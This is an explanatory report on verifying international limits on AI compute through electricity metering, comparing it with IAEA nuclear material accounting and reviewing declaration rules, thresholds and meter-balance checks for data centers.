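# Electricity Consumption as a Measure of AI Compute in International Verification

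## How nuclear material is accounted for, and what electricity shares with it

Electricity monitoring is a proposed way to check whether countries and companies keep to agreed limits on artificial intelligence (AI). Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months, and their electricity usually passes through meters owned by someone else, such as a local utility. A verifier, the body responsible for checking compliance with an agreement, could compare the meter readings with what a government has declared. So far the idea exists only in research papers and draft agreements. One draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), includes power monitoring among its tools and describes electricity data as generally less sensitive than other intelligence, and therefore easier for states to share.

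Nuclear material accounting is the obvious model for using electricity consumption to verify AI compute. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of the uranium and plutonium in most countries, and its inspectors compare those accounts with what they find on site. Only some of this method carries over to electricity, mostly for physical reasons.

### Power, computation and the meter

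Power is the rate at which a device uses electricity, measured in watts. Energy is the total used over a period, measured in watt-hours. For example, a heater that draws 1,000 watts (1 kilowatt, or kW) for three hours uses 3 kilowatt-hours (kWh). Meters add up energy, and dividing a reading by the hours it covers gives the average power. A meter that stores a reading every hour therefore shows roughly how power use rose and fell.

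Utilities meter electricity to bill for it, so their records would exist without any AI agreement. The revenue meter at a customer's premises determines the bill, and the companies that generate and carry electricity also meter the points where their networks join to settle what they owe one another. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, a study of how grid data might reveal hidden AI chips, Parshall (2026) estimates that about 85% of commercial meters in the United States log use hourly or every 15 minutes.

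An AI data center is one or more buildings full of servers, each holding several AI chips, along with the equipment that powers and cools them. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. FLOP measure the total work in a computation and FLOP/s the rate, much as watt-hours measure electrical energy and watts measure power. Because chips differ in speed, analysts usually state computing capacity in H100-equivalents, which are the combined peak speed of all the chips divided by the peak speed of one H100. The H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision.

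An H100 chip is rated at 700 watts, but the processors, memory and fans in its server also draw power. Parshall starts from a server with eight H100s, which Nvidia rates at 10.2 kW, or about 1.28 kW per chip. Real jobs use around 80% of that, or roughly 1 kW. Cooling adds between 30% and 110%, and Parshall assumes 60%. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data center's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment. If cooling is the only overhead, adding 60% gives a PUE of 1.6. On these figures, a cluster of 16 H100s draws about 26 kW at the meter, roughly as much as twenty American households.

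Published estimates of the power large sites use vary with what they include. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents use about 10 megawatts (MW, or million watts), or 1 kW each. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s, or 1.3 kW each, which is close to the full server rating with no cooling added. Parshall's assumptions would give 160 MW for the same number of chips, or 1.6 kW each.

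### The nuclear balance

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, every member other than the five recognized nuclear-weapon states accepts IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Much of the safeguards work is bookkeeping, and the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines the terms.

Nuclear accounting begins with the IAEA using a plant's design documents to divide it into material balance areas, where material can be measured as it enters, as it leaves and, when necessary, while it is inside. The IAEA also picks key measurement points, where the material is in a form that instruments can measure. The operator then logs every transfer, and the state reports each month's changes within 30 days of the end of the month. The running total, called the book inventory, is the amount of material that should be in the area.

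At intervals the operator also takes a physical inventory by measuring everything on hand, and inspectors verify it with methods of their own: counting and weighing items, checking seals, sending samples to a laboratory. The gap between the books and the physical inventory is the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Here PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the physical inventory at the end.

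In a hypothetical example, a plant that separates plutonium from used reactor fuel starts the year with 50 kg of plutonium, takes in 400 kg and ships 410 kg. Its books therefore show 40 kg at the end of the year. The operator measures 37 kg, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg.

Whether 3 kg matters depends on how accurately plutonium can be measured in that plant. When material is held in countable items, such as complete fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and any other result requires an investigation. With powders, liquids and gases there is always some difference, which may be negative. The IAEA publishes the uncertainty it expects when a plant closes its balance, as one standard deviation: 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 1% for plutonium reprocessing and 25% for a separate waste store. For the 400 kg that passed through the invented plant, 1% is 4 kg, so a gap of 3 kg cannot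 be distinguished from ordinary measurement error.

Inspectors plan around the loss of a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the IAEA cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235, the fissile isotope), and 75 kg of uranium-235 for less enriched uranium. These amounts allow for what a weapon maker would lose in processing.

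In the example, a loss of 8 kg would be two standard deviations and would probably attract attention. A plant ten times the size would have a standard deviation of 40 kg, or five significant quantities, so an annual balance could easily miss the loss of one. The IAEA therefore adds seals and surveillance cameras, and at some large plants it draws up balances much more often. In 2025 it maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Electricity accounts have the same weakness, because a fixed percentage error in a meter amounts to more energy as the load grows.

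The IAEA considers time as well as quantity. It estimates that a state that had completed its preparations could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in 7 to 10 days, and low-enriched uranium in 3 to 12 months. Under its traditional rules, the IAEA bases the frequency of inspections on these conversion times, aiming to detect a diversion before the state has made a bomb.

### Correctness and completeness

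A material balance can only test material that someone has recorded. In 1991 it emerged that Iraq, a country under IAEA safeguards, had been running a secret weapons program. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, trace the overhaul of the safeguards system to that discovery, and Mayhew, in *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*, also attributes it to concealed activities in North Korea. Since then the IAEA has required a state's declaration to be both correct, meaning that what it declares is true, and complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out.

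The agency needed new legal powers to check that states' declarations were complete, and in 1997 its board approved a model for an Additional Protocol, which each state may sign on top of its basic agreement. A state with a protocol in force reports on its uranium mines, the workshops that make listed equipment for enrichment or reprocessing, and its exports of such equipment, as well as its stocks of nuclear material. Inspectors also gain what the IAEA calls complementary access. They can visit places beyond the usual measurement points, normally with 24 hours' notice, to check for undeclared material or to resolve an inconsistency in the information the state has provided. The protocol bars them from routinely using this access to check every declared item.

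Even with these powers, the IAEA needs far longer to establish completeness. It reported that 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force in 2024. For 75 of them, it concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities. For 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. Iran stopped applying its protocol in February 2021, and the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) states that until Iran applies it again, the agency can give no credible assurance that the country has no undeclared material or activities.

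Parshall applies the same terms, completeness and correctness, to chips. Completeness means that the verifier has accounted for every chip that could train a model, and correctness means that the known chips are doing what their owner declared. An electricity meter at a declared data center tests correctness, while readings from the wider grid help test completeness because they may point to an undeclared site.

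### Electricity in the same books

Most entries in a nuclear account have an electrical counterpart.

| Nuclear accounting | Electricity |
|---|---|
| Material balance area | A site or stretch of grid with a meter on every line in and out |
| Key measurement point | A meter |
| Receipts | Energy through the upstream meter |
| Shipments | Energy through the downstream meters |
| Nuclear loss (decay, burnup in a reactor) | Losses in lines and transformers |
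| Opening and closing physical inventory | None, apart from charge in batteries |
| Material unaccounted for | Energy that no downstream meter or known loss explains |
| Significant quantity | The agreement's limit on computation, restated as energy |

The balance works because energy is conserved. The electricity that enters a line reaches the other end, except for a few percent lost as heat in the wires. Suppose the meter at the head of a local line records 50,000 kWh in a day, the customers' meters on that line add up to 48,000, and engineers estimate the losses at 1,400, leaving 600 kWh unexplained. Parshall's 16-chip cluster would use 624 kWh in a day, so a gap of this size could come from one such cluster, but it could also come from theft, a faulty meter or a poor estimate of the losses.

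Nuclear material is, if anything, harder to account for than electricity, because a reactor consumes uranium and creates plutonium. The IAEA therefore has to enter "nuclear loss" and "nuclear production" in the accounts, which it calculates partly from the operator's records of how much heat the reactor generated. This is a useful precedent because inspectors already accept an energy record as evidence of how much of something else a plant has made. However, they can also check the fuel itself, which still contains the plutonium.

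The first measurement of electricity is usually more independent than the first measurement of nuclear material. The plant operator measures nuclear material first, and the IAEA has to send people and instruments to check the result. Electricity is usually measured first by a supplier, who loses money if the reading is too low and so has a reason to catch a cheating customer. That commercial interest protects much less against a state that controls both the customer and the supplier. A government has jurisdiction over its utilities and may own them, and *How to Catch a GPU* notes that power monitoring depends on the utility's cooperation, which limits its use between adversaries.

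Electricity is also hard to do without. An operator can use less of it by running the chips half the time, but then gets half the computation or needs twice as many chips. Newer chips need somewhat less electricity for the same computation. The workaround that matters most to a verifier is off-grid supply, meaning electricity generated at or beside the facility that never passes through a public utility's meter.

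The comparison with nuclear material is weaker still when inspectors need to know what the electricity was used for. A laboratory can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, and swabs from a building can show what people handled there, but a kilowatt-hour leaves no such trace. *How to Catch a GPU* observes that a utility can see a steady 10 MW load, but that it looks much like the load of a smelter, a chip factory, a paper mill or a large hospital campus. It could also come from an ordinary data center. The survey cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 of these above 10 MW worldwide, and says this is probably an undercount. The draft superintelligence agreement contemplates sending inspectors to every aluminum smelter to check that none has been secretly converted into a data center.

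A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must declare its nuclear material, apart from small exemptions, so an undeclared stock of highly enriched uranium is already a violation. No one is legally required to justify high electricity consumption to an international body. A surprising meter reading is therefore only a reason to investigate, and inspectors would need other kinds of evidence to explain it.

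An AI agreement would limit computation, which is not conserved as energy is, so a verifier cannot draw up a balance of FLOP entering and leaving a building. The verifier has to infer FLOP from energy use, based on the type of chip, the overhead and the share of peak speed that the work achieves. This conversion also changes with newer hardware. By Parshall's estimates, 16 H100-equivalents draw about 26 kW as H100s, about 18 kW as a newer air-cooled server and about 15 kW in a liquid-cooled design. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the growth in chip performance per watt at about 1.6 times a year. After three years at that pace, each kilowatt-hour would support about four times as much computation.

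The significant quantity for plutonium can stay at 8 kg because the physics of plutonium does not change. A limit on AI written in kilowatt-hours would need regular revision, and nuclear safeguards have a poor record of revising technical lists. Two annexes to the Additional Protocol list the equipment and activities a state must report, and the protocol includes a simplified procedure for updating them. Mayhew found that nobody had used this procedure in 25 years.

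### The missing recount

The most troublesome gap in the table is the empty row for physical inventory. Iran shows why that inventory matters. The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, the country held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. If all of it were at 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* likewise gives ten weapons' worth after further enrichment, and adds that the agency and Western governments believe most of the uranium survived. Inspectors have not seen it since. The agency says it has lost "continuity of knowledge", which Al-Monitor (2026) explains as going so long without oversight that it lost track of the material. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report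 says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Iran was still refusing access to the bombed sites, and the IAEA did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared the year before.

This is a serious failure of verification, but inspectors could still repair part of it. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in June 2026 that the first aim of any visit would be to check whether the agency's seals were intact and whether material was missing (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). The uranium still exists, so if Iran presents it, inspectors can weigh it and compare the result with the June 2025 figure. This would reveal a shortfall however long they had been away.

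Unlike nuclear material, electricity cannot be measured again later. The energy that enters a data center leaves as warm air or warm water within moments. Without stocks, the balance equation shrinks to what came in, minus what went out, minus losses. These are all flows, which have to be measured as they happen. If a meter was faulty, missing, or controlled by the party it was supposed to check, no later measurement can supply the figure. A verifier can usefully reread the stored data and compare copies from the utility and the grid operator, but this only tests whether the records agree with each other.

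Unlike the electricity they use, chips are a stock that can be recounted. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) proposes a hardware inventory report for data centers, modelled on the itemized lists that states send to the IAEA, though she rates its feasibility as low until a central body has the authority to demand it. Recounting the chips against such a list would establish a site's computing capacity, but not how heavily the owner had used it. The balance method used for nuclear material can therefore be applied to electricity, provided that trustworthy meters are in place when the period begins. Without them, inspectors locked out of a data center for seventeen months could count every chip when they returned, but would have no independent way to measure how much electricity the chips had used.

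## Deciding what a data center must declare

Inspectors can check a data center's declaration against meter readings, but nobody has settled what that declaration should contain. States under nuclear safeguards, by contrast, know what they must tell the IAEA.

Without declarations, analysts have had to estimate how much electricity the world's data centers use, and published figures for 2020 differ about sixfold. An undeclared fleet could use twice the lowest estimate without pushing the world total outside that range. Mytton and Ashtine (2022), in *Sources of Data Center Energy Estimates*, traced 258 estimates to their sources and found that many relied on private data from market-research firms.

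Companies could narrow the range by publishing their own figures, but few do. *Information Is Power*, a 2026 paper by Maksimov from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites a 2024 review of 13 large operators, which found that only Google published the electricity use of its AI hardware. Only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centers' electricity use separately from the rest of the company's. A company-wide total for Amazon, for example, could include its grocery stores and warehouses.

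*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, combines expected equipment shipments with a model of each device's consumption. It projects that data centers will use 9.5% to 15.3% of US electricity in 2030, a range that partly reflects uncertainty about what companies will buy. Because the model infers electricity use from the number of machines, a verifier cannot use its result as an independent check on that number.

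### What the proposals ask for

An early account of energy monitoring for AI agreements, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), does not rely on declarations of electricity use. It classes energy monitoring among the methods that a country can use without the other side's consent. A government would obtain grid data through espionage or measure grid activity with its own devices, then estimate FLOP from the energy reaching a site. Wasil and colleagues expect coarse measurements to catch only large violations and leave a more accurate conversion to later research.

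One cited precedent is the work of economists who tested China's reported growth against its energy consumption. Those economists had an official growth rate to check. Without a declared figure for a site, a verifier can judge whether it looks too big to be legal, but can't check whether its owner has told the truth about it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relies on declarations of chips. Within 120 days, each state would register every cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. States would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

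The figure of 16 follows from the draft's limits on training, which ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring above 10²². Sixteen H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. They cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would reach the 16-chip threshold by accident. The drafters acknowledge that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. The treaty text allows 120 days for registration, but their timetable has 16-chip clusters registered only in the second year.

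Power monitoring helps with much larger sites. The drafters rate it as very useful for international verification at 10,000 H100-equivalents and above, and do not rate it for smaller sites. A site of that size draws 10 to 16 MW, several hundred times as much as a 16-chip cluster.

The view that electricity data is less sensitive than other intelligence is plausible for a monthly total, which reveals nothing about a model's code or training data. A government can also share it without exposing an informant. But a company may regard its consumption as a trade secret, and a defense ministry may not want to admit that a site exists.

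A bigger problem with using electricity to enforce this draft is that its limits on training are so low. By the drafters' figures, a single H100 would need 11,691 days, or about 281,000 hours, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At 1.6 kW, cooling included, the banned training run would use about 450 MWh, which a campus drawing 100 MW uses in four and a half hours. A monthly or annual total therefore could not rule out one such run at a campus that is allowed to operate. Declared electricity is better suited to enforcing limits on a site's size or annual computation, and to confirming that an owner has switched chips off.

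### What governments already collect

Some governments already make data centers report their electricity use, mainly to plan grids and save energy. The European Union has the most detailed rules. Under its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive, data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power must report once a year to a European database. IT power includes the power for servers, storage and network equipment, but not for cooling.

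The fields, listed in a 2024 regulation, include the site's location, owner and operator, its floor area and installed IT power, its total energy consumption, and the energy that reached the IT equipment. Others cover water, reused heat, renewable energy and data traffic. A verifier could calculate the site's PUE from the two energy figures, but no field separates AI chips from other servers.

The European Commission keeps each site's report confidential and publishes only totals. Data centers that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt. In the first round, in 2024, about a third of the data centers required to report did so.

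Texas had a similar experience with water. *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use* (Martinez, 2026) reports that fewer than a third of companies answered a state agency's survey of how much water their data centers use. A statistician can estimate the total by assuming that the other sites resemble those that replied, but a verifier has to consider that some companies may have stayed silent because they have something to hide.

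A separate European law, the AI Act, does single out AI. It requires developers of general-purpose models, with some exceptions for open ones, to document the computation used in training and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. EU officials can ask to see this. But the energy figure is for a model, which the developer may have trained in several buildings alongside other work, so no one can confirm it from a single meter.

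In the United States, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, attempted a mandatory survey of cryptocurrency miners in early 2024. It estimated that mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of the country's electricity, and it wanted better figures quickly, so it used an emergency procedure that skipped the usual public comment period. An industry group, the Texas Blockchain Council, and the mining company Riot Platforms sued, and a federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey. EIA settled within days, agreeing to destroy the answers it had received and start again with a public notice.

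The agency has moved more cautiously with data centers. In March 2026, EIA (2026) announced voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, area. It identified 196 companies there and planned to ask each about at least one data center, so even a full response would not have been a census.

In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Administrator wrote that the pilots would collect data on annual electricity consumption, on-site generation, PUE, servers and the type of data center (EIA, 2026). A second round would cover at least three more states, and a mandatory national survey would follow. Warren's office had argued that EIA already has the authority to demand such data under a 1974 law that covers facilities engaged in "major energy consumption".

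EIA proposed the national survey, Form EIA-872, on 27 November 2026. It would cover every data center with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW, and EIA expects 1,400 responses a year, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The public can comment until 26 January 2027. EIA has not yet listed the questions or said in its notice whether companies must answer. Voltgrid News found no published results from the pilots.

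A verifier could not get a single site's figures from the U.S. Energy Information Administration without the company's consent or new legislation. The agency would collect the data under a 2018 law that limits data given under a promise of confidentiality to statistical purposes, and it would publish only aggregates.

Utilities may soon provide a second American source. Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act at the start of December, and President Trump signed it on the 3rd, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). Utilities would have to report electricity sales to data centers separately, according to a Senate fact sheet cited in Edwards' *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (2026). According to the Taiwanese news report *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒, 2026), the act does this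 by having EIA change Form 861, its existing survey of utilities. The report also describes a federal decision under which utilities enter customers above 50 MW in a register of large loads.

None of these American measures clearly separates AI from other computing. The new act covers both AI data centers and cryptocurrency mines. EIA's pilot questions on servers and types of data center might identify AI sites indirectly. Maksimov wants Congress to make AI data centers report training and inference (the running of finished models) separately. EIA would remove companies' names before publishing anything.

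China's Energy Conservation Law also covers large data centers. It requires any organization that uses the equivalent of 10,000 tonnes of standard coal a year to report its energy use annually. At the conversion factor that Chinese statisticians use for electricity, this is about 81 million kWh a year, or a steady 9 MW. The requirement is the same for data centers as for other users such as steel mills, and it does not distinguish AI from other computing.

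### Which quantity, and above which threshold

The simplest quantity to declare is connection capacity, the most power that the utility has agreed to deliver. It is known before the site opens, seldom changes, and limits how much electricity the site can draw from the grid. A 100 MW connection cannot supply more than 876 million kWh in a year. However, the figure is the same whether the buildings are full or empty, and an owner may take several years to fill a campus.

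Peak power, the highest average over any hour or quarter-hour, is a better guide to how much equipment is running. Operators already give utilities an expected peak when they apply for a connection. As Maksimov points out, the utility can use this figure to decide how much to build, but not to predict how the load will behave.

Annual energy comes closest to a limit on total computation, but very different patterns of use can give the same total. A campus drawing 60 MW all year uses as much energy as one drawing 100 MW for 219 days and nothing for the rest of the year, but the second could run a much larger cluster. Declaring peak power as well would distinguish the two, because the load factor (average power divided by peak power) would be 1 for the first campus and 0.6 for the second.

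An hourly profile contains all of these figures except the connection capacity, and inspectors can compare it line by line with the utility's record. It is also the most revealing option, because a competitor might work out from it when a company began a large job or how its customer traffic was growing. A reasonable compromise is for operators to declare monthly energy and monthly peak, and to keep the hourly readings available to inspectors on request.

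The declaration must also specify where the operator measures energy. Energy measured at the property line includes cooling, so energy measured at the servers is a better basis for estimating computation. The European form includes both. A verifier needs both because it can check only the property-line figure against the utility's meter.

Existing and proposed thresholds range from the power draw of a few server cabinets to that of a large industrial plant. The conversions below use Nvidia's server rating of about 1.28 kW per H100 for thresholds based on IT equipment, and 1.6 kW per H100 for those based on the whole site.

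| Rule | Threshold | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Draft superintelligence agreement | More than 16 H100-equivalents | 16 |
| EU database | 500 kW of installed IT power | 390 |
| Proposed US survey | 1 MW of IT design capacity | 780 |
| China's energy law | About 9 MW, averaged over a year | 5,800 |
| US register of large loads | 50 MW | 31,000 |

A low threshold is useful because several small sites can work together on one training run. The paperwork would be manageable at 1 MW. EIA expects its whole survey to take companies 12,200 hours a year, or about nine hours per response. The burden of inspection is a more serious objection, because inspectors may have to visit each listed site, and most will hold no AI chips.

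A utility can apply a threshold in megawatts without entering the building, but the threshold has to fall over time as chips become more efficient. A threshold in number of chips tracks what the agreement limits, but only someone inside the building can count them. An agreement could use both and require a site to declare if it exceeds either one.

Any threshold also needs a rule about what counts as one site. EIA's proposed definition treats several buildings that share power and cooling as a single campus. A verifier would also want to add up an owner's separate sites. The draft superintelligence agreement similarly counts chips in different places as one cluster if fast links connect them or they work on the same job.

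If inspectors cannot handle every site at once, the threshold can fall in stages. The same drafters discuss covering clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty. They worry that the delay would give states more time to hide smaller clusters.

### Who declares, how often, and who may look

Several companies may share responsibility for one data center. In a colocation center, the building's owner rents space and power to tenants, who bring their own servers. The owner knows how much electricity the building uses and often how much each tenant uses. The utility knows little beyond the building's total. Each tenant knows what chips it has installed, but if the tenant is a cloud company, its customers may be the only ones who know what the chips are computing.

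EU law makes owners and operators responsible for declaring, and the new American act adds a duty for utilities. Verification works best with both, because two companies with different interests then report the same flow of electricity. Tenants should declare their own chips, since a landlord has no good way of knowing whether a tenant's list is complete. Under an international agreement, the state would collect these declarations and be responsible for them, as it is for declarations of nuclear material.

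Annual reporting takes little effort but shows changes late. EIA's survey would collect figures for 2026 during 2027, so a change in January 2027 would first appear in the 2028 returns. Most utilities bill monthly, so monthly reporting adds little work for them.

Even monthly reports would come too late to stop a violation at a large site. The drafters estimate that 100,000 H100s could pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in under three hours. Frequent reports would still improve the chance of resolving a discrepancy. Past electricity use cannot be measured again, so inspectors want to raise questions while the utility still has its detailed readings and the staff remember what they were running. Data centers should also declare some things in advance, above all any plan to enlarge a grid connection, because construction gives the verifier months of warning.

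An agreement could give different parties access to different data. Other governments would see each site's location and the size of its grid connection, and an international inspectorate would see monthly electricity figures. Hourly readings would stay with the utility and the operator until an inspector had a specific reason to ask for them. Publishing everything would expose trade secrets, and operators would fight it, as the cryptocurrency miners did. National totals alone, which the EU publishes and EIA plans to publish, would give other countries nothing to check.

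Military and intelligence sites are the hardest case. The EU's exemption for defense does little harm in a program to save energy, but in an arms-control agreement it would exclude the sites that other states worry about most. A government might agree to show inspectors only a site's total energy use and connection capacity, but they could infer little from these about what the site computes.

### A declaration for a 100 MW campus

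Suppose a campus has one building full of AI servers and another for ordinary cloud computing. Its declaration for June, which has 720 hours, might read as follows.

| Item | Declared figure | Who declares it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Two buildings, with coordinates | Owner | Other governments |
| Connection capacity | 100 MW, through two revenue meters | Owner and utility, separately | Other governments |
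| Planned changes | None in the next 12 months | Owner and utility, separately | Other governments |
| Electricity bought | 58,970 MWh | Operator and utility, separately | Inspectorate |
| Electricity generated on site | 30 MWh, in tests of backup generators | Operator | Inspectorate |
| Highest hourly power | 92 MW | Operator and utility, separately | Inspectorate |
| Energy reaching AI servers | 35,280 MWh | Operator | Inspectorate |
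| Energy reaching other IT equipment | 10,080 MWh | Operator | Inspectorate |
| AI chips installed | 48,000 H100s in 6,000 servers | Tenants | Inspectorate |
| Chip serial numbers | Separate list | Tenants | Inspectors on site |
| Hourly readings | 720 values for each meter | Operator and utility, separately | Inspectors, on request |

Inspectors could check much of this without visiting the site. The campus used 59,000 MWh in all, an average of 82 MW, which is below both the declared peak and the connection capacity. The IT equipment received 45,360 MWh, giving a PUE of 1.3, which is plausible for a modern site. A PUE of 0.9 would be impossible, and one of 2.5 would suggest that computers were using some of the electricity declared as cooling.

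The AI servers averaged 49 MW, or about 1.02 kW per chip. This is 80% of Nvidia's rating for the server, the level Parshall expects in real jobs. The utility's separate return should match the operator's monthly figures for electricity bought and highest hourly power.

The split between AI and other computing is the least secure part of the declaration because it comes from the operator's own meters inside the buildings. The utility can confirm the campus total but does not know which building holds the AI servers, so an operator could attribute some AI consumption to the cloud building without changing any figure the utility reports.

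### Declaring chips as well as electricity

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, argues for tracking chips rather than data centers. It gives two reasons besides the argument that small sites draw too little power to notice.

An AI agreement regulates what chips do, and data centers are only a rough proxy for chips. A duty to declare every data center above 5 MW, for instance, would cover hundreds or thousands of sites, some of which run governments' classified networks. Inspectors would first have to find out whether a site had any AI chips at all. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data-center electricity went to work other than AI. AI's share has probably grown since, but a register of all data centers would still include many irrelevant ones.

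Their other reason is that very few companies can make advanced chips. They count fewer than 20 fabrication plants that matter for AI chips, so a verifier could record chips as they leave the factory and follow them from there. Electricity has no comparable bottleneck, since a data center can connect to almost any strong grid.

Both arguments justify putting chips at the center of a declaration, but electricity data is still useful. Factory records work best for chips that have not been made yet. Many existing chips have passed through resellers, and the draft superintelligence agreement estimates that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025. A verifier who has lost track of a chip may still detect the power it uses. A chip register also does not show how heavily the owner uses the chips. Scher and Thiergart themselves conclude that agreements would benefit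 from monitoring both chips and electricity.

Having both declarations helps mainly because each limits what an operator can plausibly put in the other. If the tenants at the 100 MW campus had declared only 24,000 chips, their servers could have used at most about 22,000 MWh in June, even at full rating. The operator declared 35,280 MWh for AI servers, so inspectors would know that one of the declarations was false. To make them agree, the operator would have to move more than 13,000 MWh to the cloud building, which would more than double that building's declared consumption and give inspectors a reason to look inside it.

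The comparison is much less sensitive to small differences. An extra 1,000 chips would add about 730 MWh to the month's electricity use, or 2% of what the AI servers used, and a slightly busier June could explain that increase. But 1,000 chips is more than sixty times the number the draft agreement allows outside its register, so inspectors would have to count chips to find them.

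## Checking declared electricity against independent meters

The 100 MW campus declared that it bought 58,970 MWh of electricity in June. An inspector can check that figure only against someone else's measurement of the same electricity. The two measurements will never match exactly, so the inspector has to know how large a gap ordinary meter error could produce.

### Drawing up the balance

Inspectors begin by drawing a boundary around the campus and making sure that every cable crossing it has a meter. The most useful document for this is the single-line diagram, a schematic of the site's lines, transformers, switches and meters. Utilities often have one already. Elexon's *Code of Practice 2*, the current British rules for metering circuits of up to 100 megavolt-amperes (roughly 100 MW), has a section on the diagram.

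A diagram can be out of date or wrong, so inspectors have to compare it with the actual wiring. Nuclear inspectors had a much larger job of this kind at Rokkasho, a plant in northern Japan that separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. They could not check every relevant design feature, so they checked the most important ones completely and took random samples of the rest, according to Ehinger and Johnson's *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (2009). At a data center, inspectors could trace every high-voltage cable that crosses the boundary and spot-check the wiring inside.

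The next step is to list every feed. The campus has two grid lines and a set of backup generators, which produced 30 MWh in June. Inspectors would also ask about batteries, solar panels, links to neighboring sites and any temporary supply left over from construction.

They then get the meter records from the companies that hold them, without going through the data center's operator. The utility has readings from the two revenue meters at the campus, and the grid operator has readings from its own meters at the substation where the two lines begin. Elexon's *Code of Practice One* (2012), an older version of the British rules for circuits above 100 megavolt-amperes, describes metering equipment that stores half-hourly readings for at least ten days. A central computer normally collects the readings daily, and other computers can read the same data without erasing it. A verifier could therefore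 copy the readings straight from the meter, as long as it did so at least every ten days.

The meters' clocks must also agree. An hour's difference barely affects a monthly total, but it makes an hourly comparison unreliable whenever the load is changing. The British code requires the equipment to stay within ten seconds of universal time and forbids switching it to summer time.

With invented readings for the substation, the June balance might look like this.

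| Item | MWh |
|---|---|
| Grid operator's meters at the substation | 59,400 |
| Estimated losses in the lines and transformers | 300 |
| Energy expected at the campus | 59,100 |
| Utility's revenue meters at the campus | 58,970 |
| Unexplained residual | 130 |

An engineer calculates the loss figure from the hourly load as well as the monthly total, because losses in a wire rise with the square of the current. Some meters correct for losses automatically, and Elexon requires the company to record the correction and keep the evidence for it open to inspection. An international verifier would also want the right to inspect this evidence, because an inflated loss estimate can reduce any residual to zero. In nuclear accounting, the IAEA uses the term "MUF tuners" for entries, such as discards to waste, that an operator can adjust if nobody verifies them, so that the material unaccounted for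 (MUF) comes out at a convenient figure.

A residual of 130 MWh is an average of 181 kW, enough for about 113 H100s with their cooling. It could come from a load connected along the lines or from a small error in one of the figures. A negative residual would point to a faulty meter or to a power source connected along the lines.

This balance covers only the stretch between the two sets of meters. A cluster hidden inside the campus would not show up in it, because the revenue meters have already counted its electricity. Inspectors need a second balance for the inside of the campus. In June, 59,000 MWh came in and the meters on the computing equipment recorded 45,360 MWh, which leaves 13,640 MWh. If the meters on cooling and building services recorded 11,500 MWh, and engineers estimate the losses in the site's transformers and backup power systems at 2,000 MWh, the residual is 140 MWh.

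The second balance is weaker because the operator owns the inside meters and the losses are much larger. A 10% error in the loss estimate is 200 MWh, enough to run about 270 H100s at 1.02 kW each. Their cooling would show up on the cooling meters. Parshall suggests that combining grid-side accounts with power monitoring inside a declared site could tightly limit how much computing its owner could hide there, but leaves the calculation to future work.

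### How much error a meter is allowed

Standards bodies sort electricity meters into accuracy classes. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), meters in classes 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 read within 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5% of the true value at full load. For a campus drawing 100 MW, these classes allow errors of up to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 MW.

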